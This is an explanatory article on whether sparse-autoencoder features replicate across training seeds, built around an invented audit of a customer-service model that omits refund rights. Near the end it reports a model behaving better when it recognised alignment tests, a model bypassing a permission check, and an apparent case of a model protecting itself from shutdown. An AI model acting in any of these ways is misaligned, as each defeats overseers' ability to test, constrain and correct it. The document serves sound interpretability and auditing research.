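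Most of the features an auditor discards would be useless as evidence of misbehaviour. There are exceptions, such as the feature for Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two dictionaries.

The researchers also tested how much GPT-2's predictions depend on stable and unstable features. They replaced the activations at one layer with a dictionary's reconstruction, switched off randomly chosen features from one group at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than made up for unstable features being active less often. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage to the predictions and to explained variance.

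This experiment didn't test how the 38% of features between the stable and unstable groups affect the model. The average feature reappears in about 75% of runs, so an auditor who retrains once and drops every feature without a match loses about 25% of the dictionary. Unstable features account for at most 10 percentage points of that loss, and stable ones for at most 2.6 (5% of 52%). The remainder, roughly half of what the auditor drops, comes from the untested middle group.

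Delisle and Tan found that, across whole dictionaries, features with larger effects were slightly more likely to reappear, with a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19. This agrees with the GPT-2 result, although the relationship is weak. In several models, however, most of the 50 features that do the most damage when removed have no match in another run. These are mainly the features that jointly rebuild the dominant direction in the activations, about 1% of those in use. When one is removed, the others' components in other directions no longer cancel out. In four models, removing only the top 50 features' components in those other directions caused 88–100% of the damage that removing the whole features did. Their large effects are therefore mostly a by-product of how the dictionary divides up one direction.

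### Different features in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear even though the other dictionary represents the same information. Suppose ten features in one dictionary are at right angles to one another, and a feature in a second dictionary is a weighted sum of them that is equally close to all ten. Its cosine similarity with each is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so it has no match at the usual threshold of 0.7. The first dictionary can still reproduce it exactly by combining those ten features.

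*Unstable Features* reports that this happens on a large scale. To estimate how many dimensions a group of features takes up, the researchers used its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ qₖ log qₖ), where qₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

Here σₖ measures how much the feature directions spread along the *k*th of a set of perpendicular axes. If the directions spread equally along *n* axes and not at all along the others, the effective rank is *n*. In groups of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank equal to 59–65% of the number of entries in the activation (768), compared with 80–81% for stable features.

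They then took the main axes of the unstable features in one dictionary and measured how much of another dictionary's unstable features those axes captured:

share captured = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖P dᵢ‖².

The *dᵢ* are the *m* unstable directions in the second dictionary, and *P* projects each onto the axes from the first. Those axes did almost as well as the second dictionary's own. The individual features differ from run to run but occupy much the same space.

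However, the shared space is large. An effective rank of 59–65% means 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of a random direction on average. Only overlap beyond that level is evidence of shared structure. Delisle and Tan calculated the chance level for a related group, the features most closely aligned with the dominant direction. On GPT-2, where this group spans 455 dimensions, subspaces from different seeds had an agreement score of 0.683, compared with 0.592 for random subspaces. On Pythia-6.9B, where it spans only 114 dimensions, the score was 0.274, compared with 0.029 for random subspaces. Agreement was lower on Pythia-6.9B but much further above chance, so a small subspace can provide much better evidence of shared structure than a large one.

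*Unstable Features* shows how such instability can arise, using artificial 32-entry activations, each the sum of 8 out of 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and the learned directions matched the true ones poorly. As in the earlier example of three arrows, the same activation has several sparse descriptions, and different runs learn different ones. The dictionaries still agreed on the shared subspace clearly better than chance.

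The researchers could partly recover the 20 true features. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable feature was active, added the reconstruction error back to that feature's direction, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features. But this method requires knowing how many features to look for, which an auditor wouldn't know. The researchers also don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

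An auditor could use this result to report a subspace instead of a feature. In the refund example, the auditor would collect from several dictionaries the features most active on the suspicious conversations, then look for a few axes that capture most of these features in every dictionary. The report would give the length of each activation's projection onto those axes, with a random subspace of the same size for comparison. The auditor could also remove that projection from the activations and count how often the model then mentions the right to a refund. Colleagues could repeat this with new dictionaries, even if none of those dictionaries had a "withholding information" feature.

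Reporting a subspace makes the finding vaguer, because a subspace has no label of its own. One that includes withholding might also include confidentiality clauses and polite refusals. To tell these apart, the auditor would need labelled examples, which could be used to train a probe instead. Song and colleagues list measures of agreement between subspaces among the open problems, so an auditor who reports a subspace has no accepted standard to meet.

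### Rare features and rare failures

Auditors often look for behaviour that a model shows only occasionally, and features for rare things are the least likely to replicate. Song and colleagues grouped the features of a TopK dictionary on Pythia-160M by how often they were active, and measured how similar each feature was to its match in another run.

| Active tokens per million | Features | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
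|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The average for the rarest group is well below the usual threshold of 0.7. But the spread is wide, so some rare features replicate and many moderately common ones don't. This fits Lim and colleagues' finding that activation frequency alone predicts stability poorly.

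Song and colleagues explain the trend by how a dictionary divides its limited space. In a test on artificial data, they sorted 800 true features into ten groups of 80, made some groups more common than others and trained a dictionary with room for only 80 features. The number of dictionary features that went to group *i* was roughly

Dᵢ = 80 · pᵢ¹·⁴ / Σⱼ pⱼ¹·⁴,

where *pᵢ* is the group's frequency. The exponent is above 1, so rare groups get even less than their proportional share. In this test, the commonest group was ten times as frequent as the rarest. By the formula, it would get about 38 features and the rarest only one or two, to cover 80 concepts each. With so little room, different runs may learn different rare concepts or miss them altogether.

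The GPT-2 experiment provides little evidence about features this rare. Its average unstable feature was active on about 1,800 tokens per million, which would put it in the second most frequent group in the table, although a few very active features may raise that average.

Averaging over ordinary text also hides large effects on rare inputs. For a single feature,

average effect = share of tokens on which it is active × effect on those tokens.

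As an invented example, suppose switching off a common feature raises the prediction loss by 0.01 on the 0.44% of tokens where it is active. Its average effect across all tokens is 0.000044. Suppose a rare feature is active on one token in a million, and switching it off raises the loss there by 5, which makes the correct token about 150 times less probable. Its average effect is 0.000005, about a ninth of the common feature's, although its effect where it is active is 500 times as large. An auditor looking for a rare and serious failure is looking for something like the rare feature.

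Prediction loss may also be the wrong measure, because a reply that omits the right to a refund can be as fluent and predictable as one that includes it. Before discarding an unstable feature that looks relevant, the auditor should switch it off in the conversations where it is active and check whether the replies change. Even if they don't, the feature can still help the auditor find conversations worth reading.

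Auditors can also train the dictionary on text where the rare concept is more common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) point out in *Decoding Dark Matter* that dictionaries are trained to minimise average error, and learning a concept that hardly ever occurs does little to reduce it. They cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a large dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. One of their remedies is to fine-tune a general dictionary on text from the area of interest. Starting from a physics sample of about 9,200 tokens, they retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a general collection. After fine-tuning on these, the dictionary's features covered more of the rare terms in physics papers than those of a dictionary fine-tuned on the whole collection.

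The other remedy changes the loss so that the worst-reconstructed examples count for more:

tilted loss = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t · Lᵢ)],

where *Lᵢ* is the ordinary loss on example *i* and *t* sets how much extra weight large losses get. If 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the ordinary average is 1.009. The tilted loss is about 3.2 with *t* = 1 and 9.3 with *t* = 10, so training can no longer ignore the exception. Muhamed and colleagues report that this helps a dictionary cover rare concepts but makes its features less precise for controlling the model.

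In the refund example, the auditor could fine-tune several dictionaries on customer-service conversations and apply the replication standard to them. If Song and colleagues are right about frequency, features for withholding should reappear more often in these dictionaries than in general ones, though this still needs testing. The auditor must already suspect customer service, so the approach helps least with problems nobody has thought of. Song and colleagues also call for research on making rare but potentially critical features more consistent.

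### Features that replicate and still mislead

The replication standard does catch the serious error of assuming that a well-labelled feature is something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored automatically written labels for 100 features per dictionary. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

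The labels were accurate because language has a sparse structure, and a random network may preserve much of it. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every layer, while features from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

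Reappearance separates the two cases much better, as the earlier comparison with a random GPT-2 showed. According to *Unstable Features*, the difference holds over a wide range of matching thresholds. But this doesn't show that every reappearing feature is informative.

Other common tests have the same weakness as labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with some parameters fixed at or near their random starting values. One version froze the feature directions, and another required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept with one feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

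Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate these results by calling them a match. Across their models and layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small enough that a good benchmark score is weak evidence of meaningful features. Retraining with new seeds would immediately identify the version with fixed directions, because random directions in a space this large almost never match.

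That check fails if the runs share a seed. Suppose two dictionaries start from the same random directions, and each feature ends with a similarity of *c* to its starting point. If the features moved in unrelated ways, those that started from the same direction will have a similarity of about *c*² to each other. With *c* = 0.9, that is 0.81, which counts as a match even though the agreement comes entirely from the starting point. Korznikov and colleagues found similarities to the start of around 0.8 in one dictionary after a tenth of its training, when it had already reached most of its final explained variance.

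Independent runs can find the same features and still miss many others. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four types of dictionary they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so uneven frequencies accounted for a large part of what it had missed.

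This test didn't compare seeds, but the same bias towards common features should affect every run. Ten dictionaries could therefore agree closely and all lack a feature for the behaviour that worries the auditor. Replication is evidence only about the features an auditor has found, so it can't support a claim that the model has no feature for deception, or that an audit has covered everything the model represents.

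A feature can also reappear in every run because it tracks something largely unrelated to the content of the text. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied, for example, comes from enormous values at certain tokens, often the first in a text. In five of their ten models, the dictionary had one or two features closely aligned with that direction, and these reappeared in every run, so they would pass any replication test. If the suspicious conversations were shorter than the ordinary ones, such a feature might be active on a larger share of their tokens, and the auditor could mistake a difference in length for a sign of misconduct.

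Delisle and Tan also showed that a change in training can raise agreement without removing features partly aligned with the dominant direction from the top of the ranking. On GPT-2, they added a penalty on feature strengths to TopK training. The share of the 50 most important features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. Features partly aligned with the dominant direction still made up 73% of the top 50, down from 93.6%. These may not all be artefacts, because the parts of the top features outside the dominant direction also became much more similar between runs. But an auditor who saw only the rise in agreement could conclude that the dominant direction no longer affected the ranking.

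The simplest remedy, which requires no retraining, is to exclude features that align with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose absolute cosine similarity to that direction was at least 0.1, which removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features in use. Of the 50 most important features that remained, 77.5–96% had a match in another run. They were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. In a test of whether editing five features could switch a model's choice between "is" and "are", edits to the original top 50 never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After the exclusion, the success rates were 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

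## Whether the feature must be reproducible or only the finding

The tests so far mostly compare features, but a customer or regulator cares about the auditor's conclusion, and one can be reproducible without the other. Suppose a colleague of the refund auditor trains a new dictionary that has no feature for "withholding information from the user" but does have one for deadlines. The deadline feature leads the colleague to the same conversations and the same count of replies that leave out the 30-day right to a refund, so the finding is reproduced even though the feature isn't. Conversely, two auditors might have almost identical features but read the passages differently, so that one reports concealment and the other reports compliance with a confidentiality rule.

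*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even an accurate description doesn't identify a feature, because many features may fit the same words. Two reports of a "withholding information" feature could therefore describe different features, each active in different conversations.

Whether the feature must be reproducible depends on what the auditor wants to do. Colleagues can check that 12 of the 20 replies were incomplete without using the feature. But the auditor needs a reproducible feature to claim that the model represents withholding as a distinct concept, or to look for the same feature in future dictionaries.

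An auditor could publish the feature's direction, so that anyone can add the same vector to the activations and see the same change in the replies without retraining anything. But repeating the experiment doesn't establish that the feature represents a distinct concept. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, note that such an experiment shows that a feature affects behaviour, not that the dictionary has found the model's own basic units. Another dictionary might supply a different direction that works just as well.

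### Whether a feature's effects survive retraining

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a finding that seems to be reproducible even though the features behind it are not. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which are small networks trained to satisfy an equation such as the one for heat flow. For each of six equations they trained three networks, and for each network three dictionaries of 512 features. The dictionaries agreed poorly, with matched features averaging a cosine similarity of 0.353 and only 1.5% of pairs exceeding 0.7. Yet when the researchers removed the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, the network's output changed mainly in a limited region of space and time. They report that the size of this region was stable across seeds.

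However, those were the seeds of the networks, not of the dictionaries. The published procedure uses only the first of each network's three dictionaries for the removal experiments, so it doesn't test whether another dictionary would give the same result. The numbers are also unconvincing, because Patil and colleagues say that the standard deviation across networks was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads seem to combine differences between physical quantities with differences between networks.

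There is still a good reason to run the missing test. The output of these networks is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so removing a feature changes the output at position *x* and time *t* by

Δu(x, t) = z(x, t) · (w·d),

where *z* is the feature's strength, *d* is its direction and *w* holds the output weights. For a given feature, *w·d* is constant, so the output changes exactly where the feature is active. With 128 entries feeding one output, two features can point in very different directions and still have the same *w·d*. If they are also active in the same places, removing either has the same effect. A language model has many more layers after the one an auditor studies, so this can't be taken for granted there.

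Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did vary the dictionary seed, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five dictionaries and sampled 640 features. Li removed each feature, separately removed its match in another dictionary, and compared the two changes in the model's output:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖².

Here *δ* is the change from removing the original feature, *δ′* is the change from removing its match, and the sums cover 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. The pass rate was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so passing by accident must be rare.

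A close direction isn't enough to pass. At the layer where the removal happens, the error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, *ρ* is the similarity of their activity across tokens and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If *c* is 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, the error can't fall below 0.51 even when both features are active on exactly the same tokens. This simpler calculation predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Two features that count as replicated can therefore have quite different effects.

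Combining features rarely helped. For each feature without a close match, Li fitted a weighted combination of every feature in the other dictionary. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 such pairs, and at most 11 passed. This suggests that a new dictionary can cover the same region of activation space as an unstable feature, the kind of overlap described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, without reproducing the feature's effect, because the combination must also be active on the right tokens. But Li studied image models and compared the precise effects of single features. A finding such as "the model leaves out refund rights" is much coarser and could hold despite larger differences.

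Some dictionaries are small enough to avoid most of the problem. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted to list the kinds of steps reasoning models take, such as checking a result or backtracking. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained dictionaries of 5 to 50 features. When they trained a 15-feature dictionary for Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B with five seeds, 93.3% of features matched on average, or 14 of the 15. The finding is essentially the list of features, so if the features are stable, the finding should be too.

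A dictionary of 15 features can cover the common kinds of reasoning step, but it is unlikely to have a feature for something as specific as withholding refund rights. Venhoff and colleagues also kept the size at 15 throughout the stability test, so the test doesn't show whether a dictionary of 10 or 20 features would give a similar list.

### When analysts disagree about the same model

Findings can also change without any retraining. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for circuits rather than dictionaries. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same explanation. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small, using the task of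 completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

To find a circuit, an analyst has to choose how to switch components off, how to measure the effect and how strong an effect must be to count. Mahale took the options from published code and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. If *n_c* of the *N* circuits lead to statement *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

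F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from early layers, which accounted for 41.1% of the circuits, followed by late layers at 28.5%.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Circuits found with the same effect measure | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
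| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones agree more often than random ones, so they carry some information about the model. But more than a quarter of pairs still disagree about something as basic as which part of the model is responsible.

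Agreement between analyses can also be uninformative. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections came from runs in which every circuit of a given size led to the same statement. Random circuits that large also led to only one statement, because they touch every component. These large circuits probably account for most of the cases behind the most common statement, so even its 41.1% share overstates how much the analyses found in common.

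Mahale's study also varied a "seed", but this seed only selects the analyst's example sentences. Changing it doesn't retrain GPT-2, and the study uses no dictionary. Comparing only circuits that share a seed lowered the disagreement by 0.09 percentage points. This small drop doesn't show that two analysts who differ only in the seed would agree, because the pairs compared still differ in their other choices. Fixing the seed would also make no difference if every run gave a random statement.

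One objection is that different circuits may describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits with different connections often perform the same function. Mahale replies that this doesn't fit the circuits in his study. They got similar numbers of examples right, but pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of examples, barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

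This reply is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits hardly do the task. A third have only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end was about 51%, close to chance for a choice between two names. At the high end, where accuracy reached 95%, pairs agreed on 92% of examples. An auditor should probably reject the worst circuits before comparing explanations, and the 73.2% figure might then be lower. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but has not yet done so.

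### Proposed reporting standards

Mahale's proposed standard applies to the conclusion. An analyst first lists the choices that a competent person could defend, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns results into statements. The analyst then runs the combinations and finds the share that led to the commonest statement, π*. The statement is fit to file at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

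Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require the most common statement to have a share of at least 95%, 90% and 80%, respectively. The GPT-2 explanation fails at all three. Even a version with only two possible statements, written for people affected by a decision, reached 72.9%. The main attraction of this rule is that a regulator could apply it without deciding which analyst made the right choices.

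Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose a standard for reproducing the circuit itself. They recommend resampling the example sentences with replacement at least 100 times and finding the circuit again each time. The analyst then computes the Jaccard index for each pair of circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either one. They tentatively suggest that the average index should exceed 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. In their tests, on three tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the average was 0.561.

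They also want analysts to vary the method's settings and disclose when a circuit appears only under some of them. In one comparison on the Llama chat model, a circuit found with different settings had an index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit.

The two standards can give different results for the same audit. If ten dictionaries had few features in common but still led every auditor to the missing refund right, the audit would pass Mahale's test and fail a test of structure. Mahale's test is more relevant to a finding about behaviour, but an auditor who claims to know how the model produces the behaviour should have to pass both.

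Other proposals concern what a finding depends on. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same neural network behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers can post replications and failed checks at any time, and for guidelines based on those discussions. They also propose tracing each claim to the assumptions and experiments behind it, so that everyone relying on the claim is warned if one of these fails. They deliberately leave the specific standards to the community.

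If the feature in the refund audit failed to reappear, the auditor would add a warning to the claim about an internal concept but not to the count of incomplete replies.

Lin and Liu would require anyone who makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if they were wrong. None of the ten papers they examined in most detail had a section on this. The requirement is sensible and takes little work, but a list of assumptions doesn't show how often other analysts would reach the same conclusion.

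### Ten auditors with ten dictionaries

Mahale's criterion could be adapted to dictionaries. Suppose ten auditors investigate the customer-service model. Each gets a dictionary trained from a different seed and records one main finding without seeing anyone else's. Eight report that the model leaves out refund rights, one reports flattery and one finds nothing.

The commonest finding has a share of 0.8, which just passes at a tolerance of 20% and fails at 10%. The share of pairs that disagree is

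1 − (8 × 7) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.38,

so two auditors picked at random would reach different conclusions more than a third of the time. Ten is also a small sample of all the dictionaries that training could produce. The Wilson interval used earlier for single features puts the true share between about 0.49 and 0.94.

Two details of the scoring could change the verdict. The auditor who found nothing has to stay in the total, because leaving that report out would raise the share to eight of nine. Mahale's 41.1% excludes the runs that produced no circuit, and including them would lower it to 19.6%. Before the auditors start, someone also has to decide which findings count as the same. If the only categories were "treats customers badly" and "no problem", a report of flattery might count as agreement too.

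High agreement still doesn't prove that the finding is true, because the auditors may share a labelling model, a set of test conversations or an expectation about what customer-service models do wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole method on a system known to lack what the researchers are looking for. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

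The best control would be a version of the customer-service model without the refund problem. In an auditing game, the organisers can save a copy before they train the problem in. A real auditor might have to use an earlier version of the model, after checking that its replies mention the refund right. Ten more auditors then repeat the exercise on the control with new dictionaries and the same customer questions, without knowing which model they have.

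If only one of them reports missing refund rights, the dictionaries and the auditors' expectations are unlikely to explain the original result, because a gap at least as large as eight against one would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. If seven report it, the eight original reports provide almost no evidence, because a gap at least as large as eight against seven would arise by chance about half the time.

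*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence equally well, instead of picking one. The auditors should therefore publish all ten findings, including the flattery report, which may describe a second real problem that only one dictionary revealed.

A third group of ten could read the conversations without using dictionaries. If eight of them also notice the missing refund right, the finding is well supported, but the dictionaries weren't needed to reach it.

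## How the negative results changed research priorities

Asking whether a dictionary adds anything to what people can find without one also led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change its plans. In the March 2025 post that reported the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They would keep sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a tool, but planned to explore other subjects, including model diffing (looking for differences between two versions of a model), models deliberately trained to deceive, and "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

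Fundamental research here means work on understanding and improving the dictionaries themselves. The same post contains a good example. The usual sparsity penalty for JumpReLU dictionaries depends only on how often features are active on average, so training can satisfy it with a few features that are active on a large share of tokens and are often impossible to interpret. The team added a second term:

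penalty ∝ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀),

where *pᵢ* is the share of tokens on which feature *i* is active and *p₀* sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. Two features active on 20% of tokens each cost the same under the old penalty as one active on 1% and another on 39%. With *p₀* = 0.1, the new penalty is 1.20 for the first pair and 1.92 for the second. The change removed most of the very frequent features with little loss of reconstruction. But the team wasn't sure it was an improvement, because they hadn't tried the new dictionaries on a practical task, and the penalty might only have split each bad feature into several rarer ones.

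### The reasons for the decision

Smith and colleagues couldn't check a dictionary against a model's true features, so they looked for a task that mattered in its own right to test SAEs on. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as telling whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already let researchers do something new.

Besides the harmful-intent result, Smith and colleagues cite negative results from other groups: Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and Wu and colleagues on steering. Few successes included a proper baseline, and those were mostly in niche settings. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be this hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods. They also list faults in the dictionaries, including absorption,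 weak activations that don't seem to mean anything, and features that stay inactive on text they should respond to.

The team did not list seed instability among its reasons, although Paulo and Belrose had released their results two months earlier. It came closest when it doubted that SAEs find a single correct set of concepts, or that such a set exists. Features that change with the seed would have supported this doubt, but the team cited noise and absorption instead. It referred readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for further problems. Making features reproducible would therefore probably not have changed the decision.

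The team's main negative claims were that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It did not say that SAEs were useless or that others should stop working on them, and it did not rule out returning to them itself. The team found fundamental flaws very hard to distinguish from fixable ones, and praised Matryoshka dictionaries as a recent sign of progress on absorption. It was still enthusiastic about using SAEs to explore mysterious behaviour, as in Anthropic's auditing game.

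### DeepMind's later course

In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". He wanted to use several methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

In December 2025 the team made this a general policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Reverse-engineering whole networks was no longer its main goal. Instead, each project should have a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models. Researchers should first try simple methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated methods only when these fail.

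The team was more critical of its own work than it had been in March. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now described its choice of measurements as a significant tactical error. It had learned little from improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. It had learned far more from trying to use the dictionaries. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

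Google DeepMind's leading example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. Google DeepMind's researchers say they would have predicted the opposite a year earlier. They also note that the direction might include concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%, though they doubt this.

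Later the same month, the team published a large new collection of dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute the release to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models operate. On its website, Google DeepMind (2025) said it hoped researchers would use the collection to audit and debug AI agents.

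The new dictionaries use several ideas from the March post, including a penalty on very frequent features, a form of Matryoshka training and, for chat models, fine-tuning dictionaries trained on the base models. But better training hasn't yet produced a clear practical gain. Karvonen and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 for the CHIVE tests on Gemma, and the features gave no benefit. The collection makes it convenient for auditors to check whether a feature still appears when the dictionary size changes. The announcement lists variants that differ in size and sparsity, but it doesn't describe any of them as a rerun with a new seed.

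The policy hadn't changed by July 2026. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team moved most of its effort away from SAEs after "primarily negative results" on practical tasks. The team had since helped put the Gemini probes into production and built agents that report how two versions of a model behave differently. It had also started what it calls model forensics, which investigates whether suspicious behaviour came from bad intent. In one case, a model that seemed to be protecting itself from shutdown was responding to ambiguous instructions. The summary describes Gemma Scope 2 as infrastructure for outside researchers. Shah and Farquhar also want interpretability researchers to prepare for models whose reasoning people can no longer read as text, so the team still expects to need ways of reading activations.

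### Tools that describe activations in words

Anthropic has kept using such tools in its audits. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work there, wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic's system cards frequently rely on tools like those that failed to help in CHIVE. They still consider the tools valuable as evidence about internal states, but point out that a statement about what a model believed often implies a causal claim. For example, if a system card reports that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it not seen the bypass that way. Testing whether it would have done so requires an experiment.

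Anthropic now uses sparse autoencoders alongside other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) says that sparse autoencoders have taught researchers a great deal, but that their output still needs interpreting. A natural-language autoencoder instead describes an activation in words, and a second language model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. In July 2026, Anthropic also presented the J-space, a set of directions tied to the tokens in a model's vocabulary, as a practical way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying.

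These tools change the reproducibility problem but don't clearly solve it. Two natural-language autoencoders have no features to match, but separate training runs could produce different descriptions of the same activation, and an auditor would have to decide whether the descriptions mean the same thing. With the J-space, every auditor of a model starts from the same vocabulary, but "withholding information from the user" isn't a token, so the auditor would have to infer it from related words.

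In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that activation oracles invent answers and can be vague. They also warn that an oracle may perform well by recovering the text behind an activation, without revealing how the model interpreted that text. They changed the training in four ways, including more realistic training conversations and activations from more layers. They report that this improved the oracles' abilities only marginally but made them much more pleasant to use. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, is a co-author, so he shares the interest in these tools.

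### Groups still working on dictionaries

Anthropic hasn't dropped dictionary research either. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes early work on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and calls SAEs a valuable tool, although Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting. Outside the large laboratories, Song and colleagues want the field to make consistency between runs a standard goal, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect larger dictionaries to keep recovering more of a model's real features. Neither argument conflicts with DeepMind's reasons, because a method can become more consistent without becoming more useful.

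Some researchers reject the choice between practical tasks and complete understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply from December 2025, agrees with the DeepMind team about testing ideas against real behaviour, but argues for training interpretability tools end to end on data. Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar, using the results of their prompt edits to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change the models' own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on a kind of test they hadn't been trained on.

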